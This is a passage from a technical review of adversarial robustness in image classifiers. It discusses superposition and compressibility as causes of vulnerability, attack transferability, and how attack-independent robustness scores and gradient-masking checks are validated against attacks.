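If a few directions are unusually steep, one perturbation along them should fool the network on many images. Making all the weights larger should not have this effect, because it steepens all directions equally. Barsbey and colleagues tested this with two series of fully connected CIFAR-10 networks. In one, they increased the penalty on rows while keeping each layer's Frobenius norm fixed. In the other, they used no penalty and fixed the Frobenius norm at progressively higher values.

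Both changes made the networks more vulnerable to perturbations tailored to individual images, but only compressibility also made them vulnerable to universal perturbations. The same was true of ResNet18. Training against universal perturbations made the dominant rows more equal in size than training against ordinary adversarial examples did. This fits the idea that universal perturbations depend on a few especially steep directions.

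The series with larger weights is harder to interpret because the fully connected networks had no bias terms, the constants that a layer normally adds to its outputs. Without bias terms, enlarging a ReLU network's weights only rescales its scores, so the larger weights can't have reduced robustness by themselves. Training with a larger fixed norm must have led the networks to learn different decision boundaries. The comparison still shows that tailored attacks can become easier without universal attacks becoming easier.

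### How overlapping features add up

A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ the feature's strength. The layer's activation is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ, and reading feature j from it gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ),

where the sum covers every other feature. This sum is the interference. It is usually small on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove small false readings. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing them so that their effects on the target all have the same sign.

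Suppose the attacker controls m features independently and each overlaps the target by c. Changing feature i by δᵢ moves the target's reading by c(δ₁ + … + δₘ). If the changes have a total ℓ2 length of ε, this sum is largest when every δᵢ equals ε/√m. The target then moves by

m · c · ε/√m = εc√m.

With 100 features, an overlap of 0.1 and a budget of 1, each feature changes by 0.1 and contributes only 0.01. Together they move the target by 1, as much as if the attacker had used the whole budget on the target itself. If an overlap is negative, the attacker lowers that feature instead of raising it.

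Packing more features into the same space forces them to overlap more. When M features are spread as evenly as possible over n dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one feature with all M features, including itself, add up to M/n. An attacker who can change every feature can then move a reading by up to ε√(M/n), compared with ε if no features overlap. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the reading can move 2.24 times as far. The risk therefore depends on the number of features per dimension, and doubling both M and n doesn't change it.

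This argument depends on the assumption of independent control. An attacker who could only change the layer's activation directly, by a length of at most ε, could move a reading by at most ε, whether or not the features overlapped. Superposition helps the attacker because an earlier step has combined many separate changes into a few dimensions.

### Changing superposition in toy models

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in a toy model based on one from Elhage et al. (2022). The model is trained to reconstruct 100 input features after compressing them into 20 hidden units. In a toy model, researchers know every feature and can measure every overlap.

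In the first intervention, Gorton and Lewis varied how often features were active, from always to 10% of the time, across 30 models. When features are rarely active together, interference does less harm on average, so the models learned to represent more features per dimension. They then attacked each model with changes of up to 10% of the average input length and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, and the correlation was about 0.99 when the attack was calculated from the overlaps between features.

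This intervention also changes the data, which could affect vulnerability directly. Gorton and Lewis argue that any such bias should hide the effect, because fewer active features should make a model harder to attack. The second intervention avoids the problem by using the same data with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training made the models more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of models Gorton and Lewis compared in detail, the average overlap was about twice as large in the non-robust model.

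In one exception, vulnerability dipped when features formed antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions. Such a layer holds two features per dimension, but each feature overlaps with only one other. Raising one feature lowers the reading of the other, and the ReLU prevents that reading from falling below zero. This probably explains the dip, although Gorton and Lewis leave the question open. They also found that robust models were often less vulnerable than expected from their number of features per dimension, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

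*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same set-up to examine which features adversarial training removes. The dropped features had more interference on average than the remaining ones, which tended to form antipodal pairs. This fits the superposition account and shows that training for robustness can reduce superposition. But adversarial training changes several things at once, so the first intervention is better evidence that superposition causes vulnerability.

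That reduction does not always occur. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that the effect of adversarial training depends on how complex the task is relative to the network's capacity. On simple tasks with capacity to spare, the number of features grew as networks became more robust. The study estimated the number of features from the spread of activity in a separate model, so its counts are not directly comparable with those from the toy model.

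### Indirect evidence from ResNet18

No one knows all the features in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large set. Heavy superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild, because there are more features to learn and more of them are active at once.

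Gorton and Lewis fitted autoencoders to ResNet18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. When each autoencoder could use the same number of directions per input, reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks. They interpret this as less superposition, and say they can't think of another change that would lower the error.

One plausible alternative explanation is that adversarial training makes a layer's activations vary along fewer directions. Such activations are easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also conclude in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that untested confounding factors limit what the reconstruction error can show about the number of features or their interference.

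Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder directions were active. In the last group of layers, the average was 126 for ordinary pictures and 351 for pictures attacked with PGD, as expected if attacks activate many interfering features. But the fast gradient sign method raised the count only to 128. An autoencoder may also use more directions because attacked activations differ from those it learned to rebuild.

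### Predicting attacks from overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied features that can be read directly from the weights. A classifier's last layer has a weight vector for each class, which turns the layer's input into that class's score. If there are more classes than dimensions, these vectors must overlap.

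Their toy task has k classes, and each input value is evidence for one of them. The correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and then calculates the class scores. The researchers could recompute the correct answer after each attack, so they didn't count attacks that changed it.

Let E be the matrix that compresses the input and w_c the weight vector for class c. A change δ raises the score of a target class t relative to the original class s by

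δ · Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

For a given ℓ2 length, this is largest when δ points in the direction Eᵀ(w_t − w_s). In the trained networks, the direction used to store evidence for a class nearly matched the direction used to read it. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for each class c in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s).

The best attack can involve classes that seem irrelevant to it. Suppose class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1) and class 3 has (0.71, 0.71). To move an input from class 1 to class 2, the best attack lowers the evidence for class 1 and raises the evidence for class 2 by the same amount, while the evidence for class 3 stays the same. If class 3 instead has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the best attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.41 times as much as it raises the evidence for class 2. The optimal attacks differ even though both networks have two dimensions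 and the same rank.

PGD's perturbations closely matched the predicted ones. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. On its own, this is weak evidence for superposition. The predicted direction is the gradient of the margin, and PGD follows gradients, so the two should agree closely in any linear network. Attacks that don't use the network's gradients matched less closely. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.79 for an attack that estimates gradients from the scores and 0.55 for one based on random search.

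Experiments that changed the overlaps are more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When the researchers kept one class at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class. The table shows robust accuracy as the number of classes per dimension increases.

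| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder in other ways, but that can't explain the whole effect, because robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

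### Why attacks transfer

The overlaps may also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Stevinson and colleagues proved that two of their linear networks have the same optimal attacks if one network's internal directions are a rotation of the other's. This follows almost by definition, because two such networks give the same scores for every input. The proof doesn't explain why separately trained networks would arrive at similar arrangements, which is the more interesting question.

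Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tended to be active together. With independent inputs, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a circle, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and 98% transferred. They explain that interference between features hurts performance, so training favors arrangements in which features that often occur together don't disturb each other. Stronger correlations leave fewer good arrangements.

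This is compatible with the idea that attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features, since both explanations rely on the networks sharing data. In the toy task, however, every input value is genuine evidence for its class and a network with enough dimensions is robust, so the fragility comes from how the network stores the evidence.

The transfer rates come from toy networks. Vision transformers trained from different starting weights on CIFAR-10 developed similar overlaps between classes, as the explanation requires. But when training started from a transformer pretrained on millions of other images, the classes were almost equally spaced and their order varied at random between runs. If overlaps govern transfer in real networks, attacks should transfer less well between networks trained this way.

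### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

To study larger networks, Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer. For each successful attack, they compared its effect on the class scores with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class vectors. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have inflated the correlation. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255. "Corrupted" refers to images with ordinary defects such as blur or noise.

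| Width of added layer | Average overlap | Correlation with prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100, where it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 networks with the same added layer were at least 94.5% accurate and their correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as the layer widened, so low clean accuracy doesn't explain the pattern.

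However, part of this correlation follows from how it is calculated. Every class score depends on the narrow layer, so an attack's first-order effect on the scores equals the class vectors multiplied by the change in that layer's activation. The prediction multiplies the same class vectors by the direction from the original class to the target. The correlation therefore measures how closely the change in activation follows that direction. Because the layer has only two dimensions, a successful attack has few other ways to change the activation.

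The accuracy figures are a greater problem for the superposition account. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions reduced the average overlap by about 80%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. As a share of clean accuracy, it fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues note that accuracy on corrupted pictures rose along with clean accuracy while adversarial accuracy stayed low, and conclude that a lack of capacity does not fully explain the vulnerability. But the same figures suggest that overlap between classes in the last layer was not the main cause either. Removing the overlap in the toy networks removed the adversarial examples, whereas reducing it in the transformers mostly changed which other classes the attacks affected.

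### Primary cause or sufficient cause

Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. They argue that it could explain why these examples exist in nearly all networks, look like noise and transfer between networks. It could also explain why making a network robust tends to reduce its accuracy, since a network that gives up superposition can represent fewer features. But they acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they could not measure how much superposition contributes to its vulnerability.

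Stevinson and colleagues make the narrower claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, and the evidence supports this better. A two-class linear classifier with 3,072 inputs has a single decision direction and no superposition, yet a tiny change to every pixel can fool it. Superposition can create vulnerability on its own, but how much it creates depends on how the features are arranged. The antipodal pairs in Gorton and Lewis's models, for example, are a form of superposition that does comparatively little harm.

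It is not known whether superposition is the main cause in ordinary networks. The experiments that change superposition and find the predicted change in robustness all use toy models. The transformer experiments cover only the classes in the last layer, while most features in a deep network are unlabelled and lie in earlier layers. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability but do not show how common or necessary the mechanism is in deep networks. Stevinson and colleagues add that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input. Removing superposition might therefore improve robustness only slightly if another weakness is almost as easy to exploit.

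*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune language models so that their features are nearly at right angles, while preserving task performance. It leaves open whether this also makes the models harder to attack, but the method may now make it possible to test that.

### How the two accounts fit together

The two accounts are largely compatible, and in the simplest case they give the same number. A matrix whose columns are M unit-length feature directions has a Frobenius norm of √M. If the features are all at right angles, its M singular values are all 1. If the network spreads them evenly over only n dimensions, the matrix has n non-zero singular values, each equal to √(M/n), which is also the factor by which overlaps increase the attacker's effect on a reading. Packing features into fewer dimensions therefore also concentrates the weights in fewer directions,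 each with a larger singular value.

Singular values show which directions a layer amplifies and by how much, while overlaps show which features or classes a movement in those directions affects. Stevinson and colleagues, whose team includes two researchers from the compressibility study, therefore present their account as a refinement of explanations based on low rank.

Compression and superposition can each occur without the other. A two-class network may have highly compressible layers but only one feature that matters. Conversely, a layer that spreads 100 features evenly over 20 dimensions has heavily overlapping features, but its 20 singular values are equal, so it isn't compressible relative to its own width. A measure of compressibility alone would miss this overlap.

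Weight decay, a common training penalty that shrinks weights, may link the two mechanisms. Stevinson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 transformers with no added bottleneck and increased the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the network's internal representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the attacks and the predictions from class overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Both accounts would predict greater vulnerability, because fewer dimensions mean more overlap and, for weights of the same total size, larger singular values.

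Weight decay lowers rank, but it also reduces the total size of the weights, and Barsbey and colleagues found that a penalty with both effects could slightly improve robustness before it did harm. For the transformers with different weight decay, Stevinson and colleagues reported how closely the attacks matched the overlaps but did not report how often the attacks succeeded. Lower rank clearly changed the form of the attacks, but it is not yet known whether it made these networks easier to fool.

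## How far agreement with attacks validates a measure

Researchers usually test an attack-independent score by comparing it with attack results, which is circular because the score is meant to make those results unnecessary. Agreement with a weak attack proves little, since the score and the attack may fail on the same networks. If the attack is strong, researchers can run it instead, so the score is useful only if it adds something, such as speed, a guarantee or an explanation.

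How far agreement with an attack validates a measure depends heavily on which attack is used. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) attacked eleven published CIFAR-10 defences with changes of up to 8/255. Under PGD, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter ranked first and second, with robust accuracies of 73.5% and 67.5%. Under AutoAttack, both fell to 39.0%, and only one of the other nine did worse. A score that agreed perfectly with PGD would therefore have ranked two of the weakest networks as the most robust.

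### Four standards

What agreement with attacks can prove also depends on what the score is for. A score meant to give a safe distance must not exceed the minimum distortion on any input. One adversarial example inside that distance refutes the score, as happened to CLEVER, but confirming it requires a proof.

A score for choosing between networks only has to rank them correctly; it doesn't have to be a valid lower bound on their minimum distortion. Suppose two networks have minimum distortions of 1.0 and 0.8. Scores of 0.1 and 0.4 are valid lower bounds but rank the networks in the wrong order, while scores of 10 and 8 rank them correctly but are too high to be lower bounds.

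Predicting attack results for new networks is harder than ranking a known set, because researchers have to fix the formula and its settings before they see those results. GREAT Score's calibrated ranking did not meet this standard. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) set a stricter standard for measures of ordinary generalisation, requiring the relationship to hold in every training environment and not just on average. None of its 24 measures met that standard across CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and averaging had hidden some of the failures.

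A causal account requires an intervention that changes only the property in question. The toy models of superposition come close to providing one, but correlations across trained networks do not, however many networks are compared.

### Correlations across 1,344 networks

*Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of this kind, with 1,344 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks differed in architecture, training method, number of attack steps in training, optimiser, batch size, data augmentation, and use of extra data and early stopping. The four training methods were ordinary training, standard adversarial training and two variants of it, TRADES and MART.

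They compared 17 measures, some of them in two versions, with the robust generalization gap, which is a network's accuracy under attack on its training images minus its accuracy under attack on test images. The attack was ten-step PGD, and the gap ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

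The table shows some of the results. For the columns headed "method fixed", Kim and colleagues calculated τ separately for each training method and averaged the four values.

| Measure, on training pictures | Gap, all networks | Gap, method fixed | Robust accuracy, all networks | Robust accuracy, method fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on PGD examples | −0.78 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.52 |
| Probability margin on PGD examples | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
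| Sensitivity to weight noise, on PGD examples | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Input gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Distance from initial weights | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The two strongest measures have a built-in advantage because a network with a low loss on attacked training images has high robust accuracy on them, and that accuracy is the first term of the gap. Both measures also require running PGD.

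The input gradient norm requires no attack, and its correlation with the gap held when the training method was fixed. Among networks with similar losses on PGD examples, it was the best indicator, with a τ of −0.35. The negative sign means that networks with larger gradients had smaller gaps. A small gap is not evidence of robustness, however, because an ordinary network that PGD defeats on every training and test picture has a gap of zero. A small gradient on training pictures may be a sign of overfitting rather than robustness, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients shrank on training pictures while they grew on test pictures.

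The same distinction explains an apparent conflict over flatness, which describes how little the loss rises when the weights change. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) found that flatter networks had a lower loss under attack. Kim and colleagues, using the same average-case measure, found that flatter networks had larger gaps, and called flatness a poor indicator. But flatter networks in their data also had higher robust accuracy (τ = 0.42), so the two studies agree about performance under attack, which matters more to a user than the gap.

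Distance from the initial weights correlated weakly with the gap, and that correlation almost disappeared once the training method was fixed. Boundary thickness, a kind of margin measured along the line from an image to its adversarial example, had no overall correlation with the gap but a strong one among networks that used standard adversarial training. Kim and colleagues point out that the researchers who proposed boundary thickness had compared only networks of that type.

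They also tried varying one setting at a time, and found that τ varied so much that no measure looked reliable. Part of that variation comes from how few networks are compared. When a setting has only two values, each comparison involves two networks, so τ can only be 1 or −1 if there are no ties. An average of −0.86 then always has a standard deviation of 0.51, which they report for the loss on PGD examples when they varied the number of attack steps.

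Kim and colleagues fitted linear formulas to four fifths of the networks and tested them on the rest. A formula using only the loss on PGD examples ranked the held-out networks by gap with an average τ of 0.72, and one using four measures reached 0.82. The held-out networks came from the same training recipes, so the test doesn't show how well the formulas work on new designs. Robust accuracy was much harder to predict than the gap. In a separate analysis of the more robust networks, the best formula explained 48% of the variation in robust accuracy, compared with 91% for the gap.

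### How mixed groups create a correlation

A high correlation can arise simply because a study mixes ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Suppose a score gives these results for eight networks:

| Training | Scores | Robust accuracies, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3%, 1%, 4%, 2% |
| Adversarial | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 53%, 51%, 54%, 52% |

Across all eight networks, the Pearson correlation between score and robust accuracy is 0.97. Kendall's τ is 0.57, because the score correctly orders all 16 pairs that contain one network with adversarial training and one without. Within each group, both correlations are exactly zero. The score therefore shows whether a network had adversarial training, which its developers already know, but cannot help anyone choose between two adversarially trained networks.

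The weight-noise measure in Kim and colleagues' study behaved similarly. It is the reciprocal of the largest random change to the weights that raises the error on PGD examples by less than ten percentage points. A network that already gets nearly all of those examples wrong cannot get ten points worse, so it tolerates any amount of noise and its value is close to zero. The measure therefore separates robust networks from non-robust ones almost automatically. When Kim and colleagues kept only networks with a fairly low loss on PGD examples, the measure's τ with the gap fell from 0.59 to 0.26.

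### Several scores on the same networks

In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared several scores on 38 systems. Their own score, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), takes one loss gradient per picture, keeps mainly the gradient's signs, and measures how well the edges in the resulting map match the edges in the picture. It rests on the hypothesis that robust networks respond most strongly where the picture has visible structure.

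The competing methods were CLEVER, GREAT Score, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and a linearised distance, which divides the margin by the norm of its gradient at the photograph. Each method ranked the networks using ten unlabelled photographs of faces or places. The table shows the percentage of network pairs that each method put in the same order as 50-step PGD, averaged over the two kinds of photograph. Guessing would give 50%.

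| Method | 13 classifiers, ℓ2 | 14 classifiers, ℓ∞ | 7 vision-language classifiers, ℓ∞ | 5 question-answering models, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score | 43% | 48% | 60% | 45% |
| FGSM | 53% | 41% | 42% | 56% |
| CLEVER | 88% | 82% | 73% | 43% |
| Linearised distance | 88% | 76% | 75% | 59% |
| SGA | 96% | 87% | 78% | 73% |

The test conditions put the competing measures at a disadvantage. CLEVER used 10 batches of 50 samples instead of 500 batches of 1,024. GREAT Score normally uses generated images of known classes, but here it received photographs labeled with each network's own prediction, so it measured little more than confidence. The question-answering models produce free text and have no class margins, so Wang and colleagues had to invent substitutes for three of the scores.

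The agreement in the ℓ2 column is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it mostly reflects how strongly each network was trained to resist attacks. The 13 networks are one ordinary network and 12 adversarially trained ones, in three sizes and with four training limits. In the PGD ranking, every network trained with a larger limit is above every network trained with a smaller one. Sorting by training limit alone therefore puts 66 of the 78 pairs in the same order as PGD, and guessing the rest gives 92% agreement on average, more than CLEVER achieved. Sorting by limit and then by size reproduces the PGD ranking exactly. An outside auditor may not know the training limits, and so may be unable to sort the networks this way.

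SGA has 4,608 possible configurations. Wang and colleagues' main version uses the one that spreads the networks' scores most widely, which they choose without attack results. Its average agreement was 84%. When they instead used PGD's ranking to pick the best configuration, the average rose to 98%, and to at least 99% for the five question-answering models. They present this as an upper limit, not a usable method. Even as an upper limit it is weak evidence, because five models have only 120 possible orders, and a search through thousands of configurations is likely to find one that gives an order close to PGD's.

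They also shuffled the positions of the gradient's values, which lowered average agreement from 84% to 62%, so the score evidently depends on where the gradient is strong. But the shuffling changed the score, not the networks, so it does not show that aligned gradients make a network robust.

One disagreement between PGD and SGA illustrates the circularity. A vision-language classifier ranked first of seven under PGD, with a robust accuracy of 30%, but usually fifth under SGA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two methods may capture different aspects of robustness. PGD, the only attack they used on these seven networks, may also have missed adversarial examples, and only a stronger attack could settle that.

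SGA's speed is an advantage, though the total running times exaggerate it. SGA ranked 14 classifiers in 18 seconds, whereas AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on one. But AutoAttack processed 1,000 pictures, and SGA used only ten per network. Per picture and network, SGA was about 150 times faster, partly because AutoAttack was running on one of the largest networks.

Two other recent comparisons used fewer networks. Zhang and colleagues found that the average of their Fisher norm ranked four CIFAR-10 networks in the same order as CLEVER, and concluded that it could replace CLEVER to some extent. Four networks can be ranked in only 24 ways, so with several measures to compare, a match could easily be a coincidence. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a τ of 0.82 between an attack-free score called RDI and AutoAttack on ten leading RobustBench networks, which means that the two agreed on the order of about 41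 of the 45 pairs. This is a harder test than most because the group contains no ordinary networks to inflate the correlation.

### Measuring gradient masking

Gradient masking can distort the results of both attacks and gradient-based scores, so evaluators need a way to detect it. Gomes proposed measuring its degree instead of treating it as present or absent. The two measures that worked best use cosine similarity. One compares the changes that FGSM and PGD make to the same image. The other, called PGD collinearity, compares PGD's changes after consecutive steps. A low value means that the gradient at the image is a poor guide to where the loss is highest.

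A network trained against FGSM with a limit of 16/255 is an example of masking. It correctly classified 71.0% of clean pictures, 77.0% of pictures attacked with FGSM at 8/255, and none of those attacked with PGD. Its FGSM–PGD similarity was 0.07, compared with 0.72 for a network trained against PGD at 8/255. Of eleven published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter scored 0.45 and 0.48, and the other nine scored between 0.65 and 0.77.

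However, two fully trained networks with no defence scored 0.06 and 0.07, as low as the worst cases of masking. Low similarity is therefore a warning sign of masking only when a network also appears robust. Gomes adds that the similarity values depend on the architecture, so each architecture needs a robust network for comparison.

Validating these measures is also circular. Gomes judged them by how closely they tracked the gap between FGSM accuracy and accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack. That works for defences that stop single-step attacks but not iterative ones. If large scores reduce the computed gradient to zero, the similarity is meaningless. The masking check in *Auto-ART* flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to mask their gradients. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 64% to 100%, and it does not account for false alarms.

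### How reliable the attacks are

A sound attack can still be a poor reference if its software is faulty. Cinà and colleagues identify three inconsistencies in published tests: researchers attack different networks and report different quantities, developers of public software libraries rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and researchers give some attacks more restarts or tuning than others.

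Their benchmark ran 102 attacks, each with the same limit on forward and backward passes, on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each network, it plots robust accuracy under each attack against the size of the change to the input, then scores the attack by how close its curve comes to the lowest accuracy any attack reached at each size. Two libraries' versions of one AutoAttack component gave very different results because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Other implementations crashed or mishandled class labels. *AttackBench* (2024), the full account of the benchmark, covers more than 800 configurations and reports that very few attacks outperform all their competitors.

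A perfect score in this benchmark means only that an attack matched the best known result. All the attacks in the collection will score well on a network with masked gradients if they all fail on it.

Small changes to a standard test can also affect its results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a version of AutoAttack with one component removed and 40 steps instead of 100. This version gave accuracies about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's.

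### What to report beside a score

A careful evaluator should publish the following with any attack-independent score:

- The settings, including the norm, the source and number of pictures, and how the evaluator chose each adjustable value. If attack results influenced any choice, the score is no longer attack-independent.
- For a claimed safe distance, the number of individual pictures on which an attack succeeded inside it.
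- The attack used for comparison, with its software version, steps, restarts and size limits. A checklist by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), calls for varied attacks, attacks adapted to the defence, and evidence that they have converged. Results at more than one attack budget are also useful, since comparisons between networks can change as the budget grows, the subject of *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026).
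- The number of networks, and the correlation within each training method and architecture as well as overall. A simple baseline, such as ranking by training limit, shows whether the score adds anything.
- The score after multiplying the network's outputs by 10, to show whether it partly measures scale.
- Results for separate classes and norms. *GF-Score* (2026) broke GREAT Score down by class for 17 CIFAR-10 networks and found that "cat" was consistently the most vulnerable class. Networks with higher overall scores tended to have larger differences between their strongest and weakest classes.
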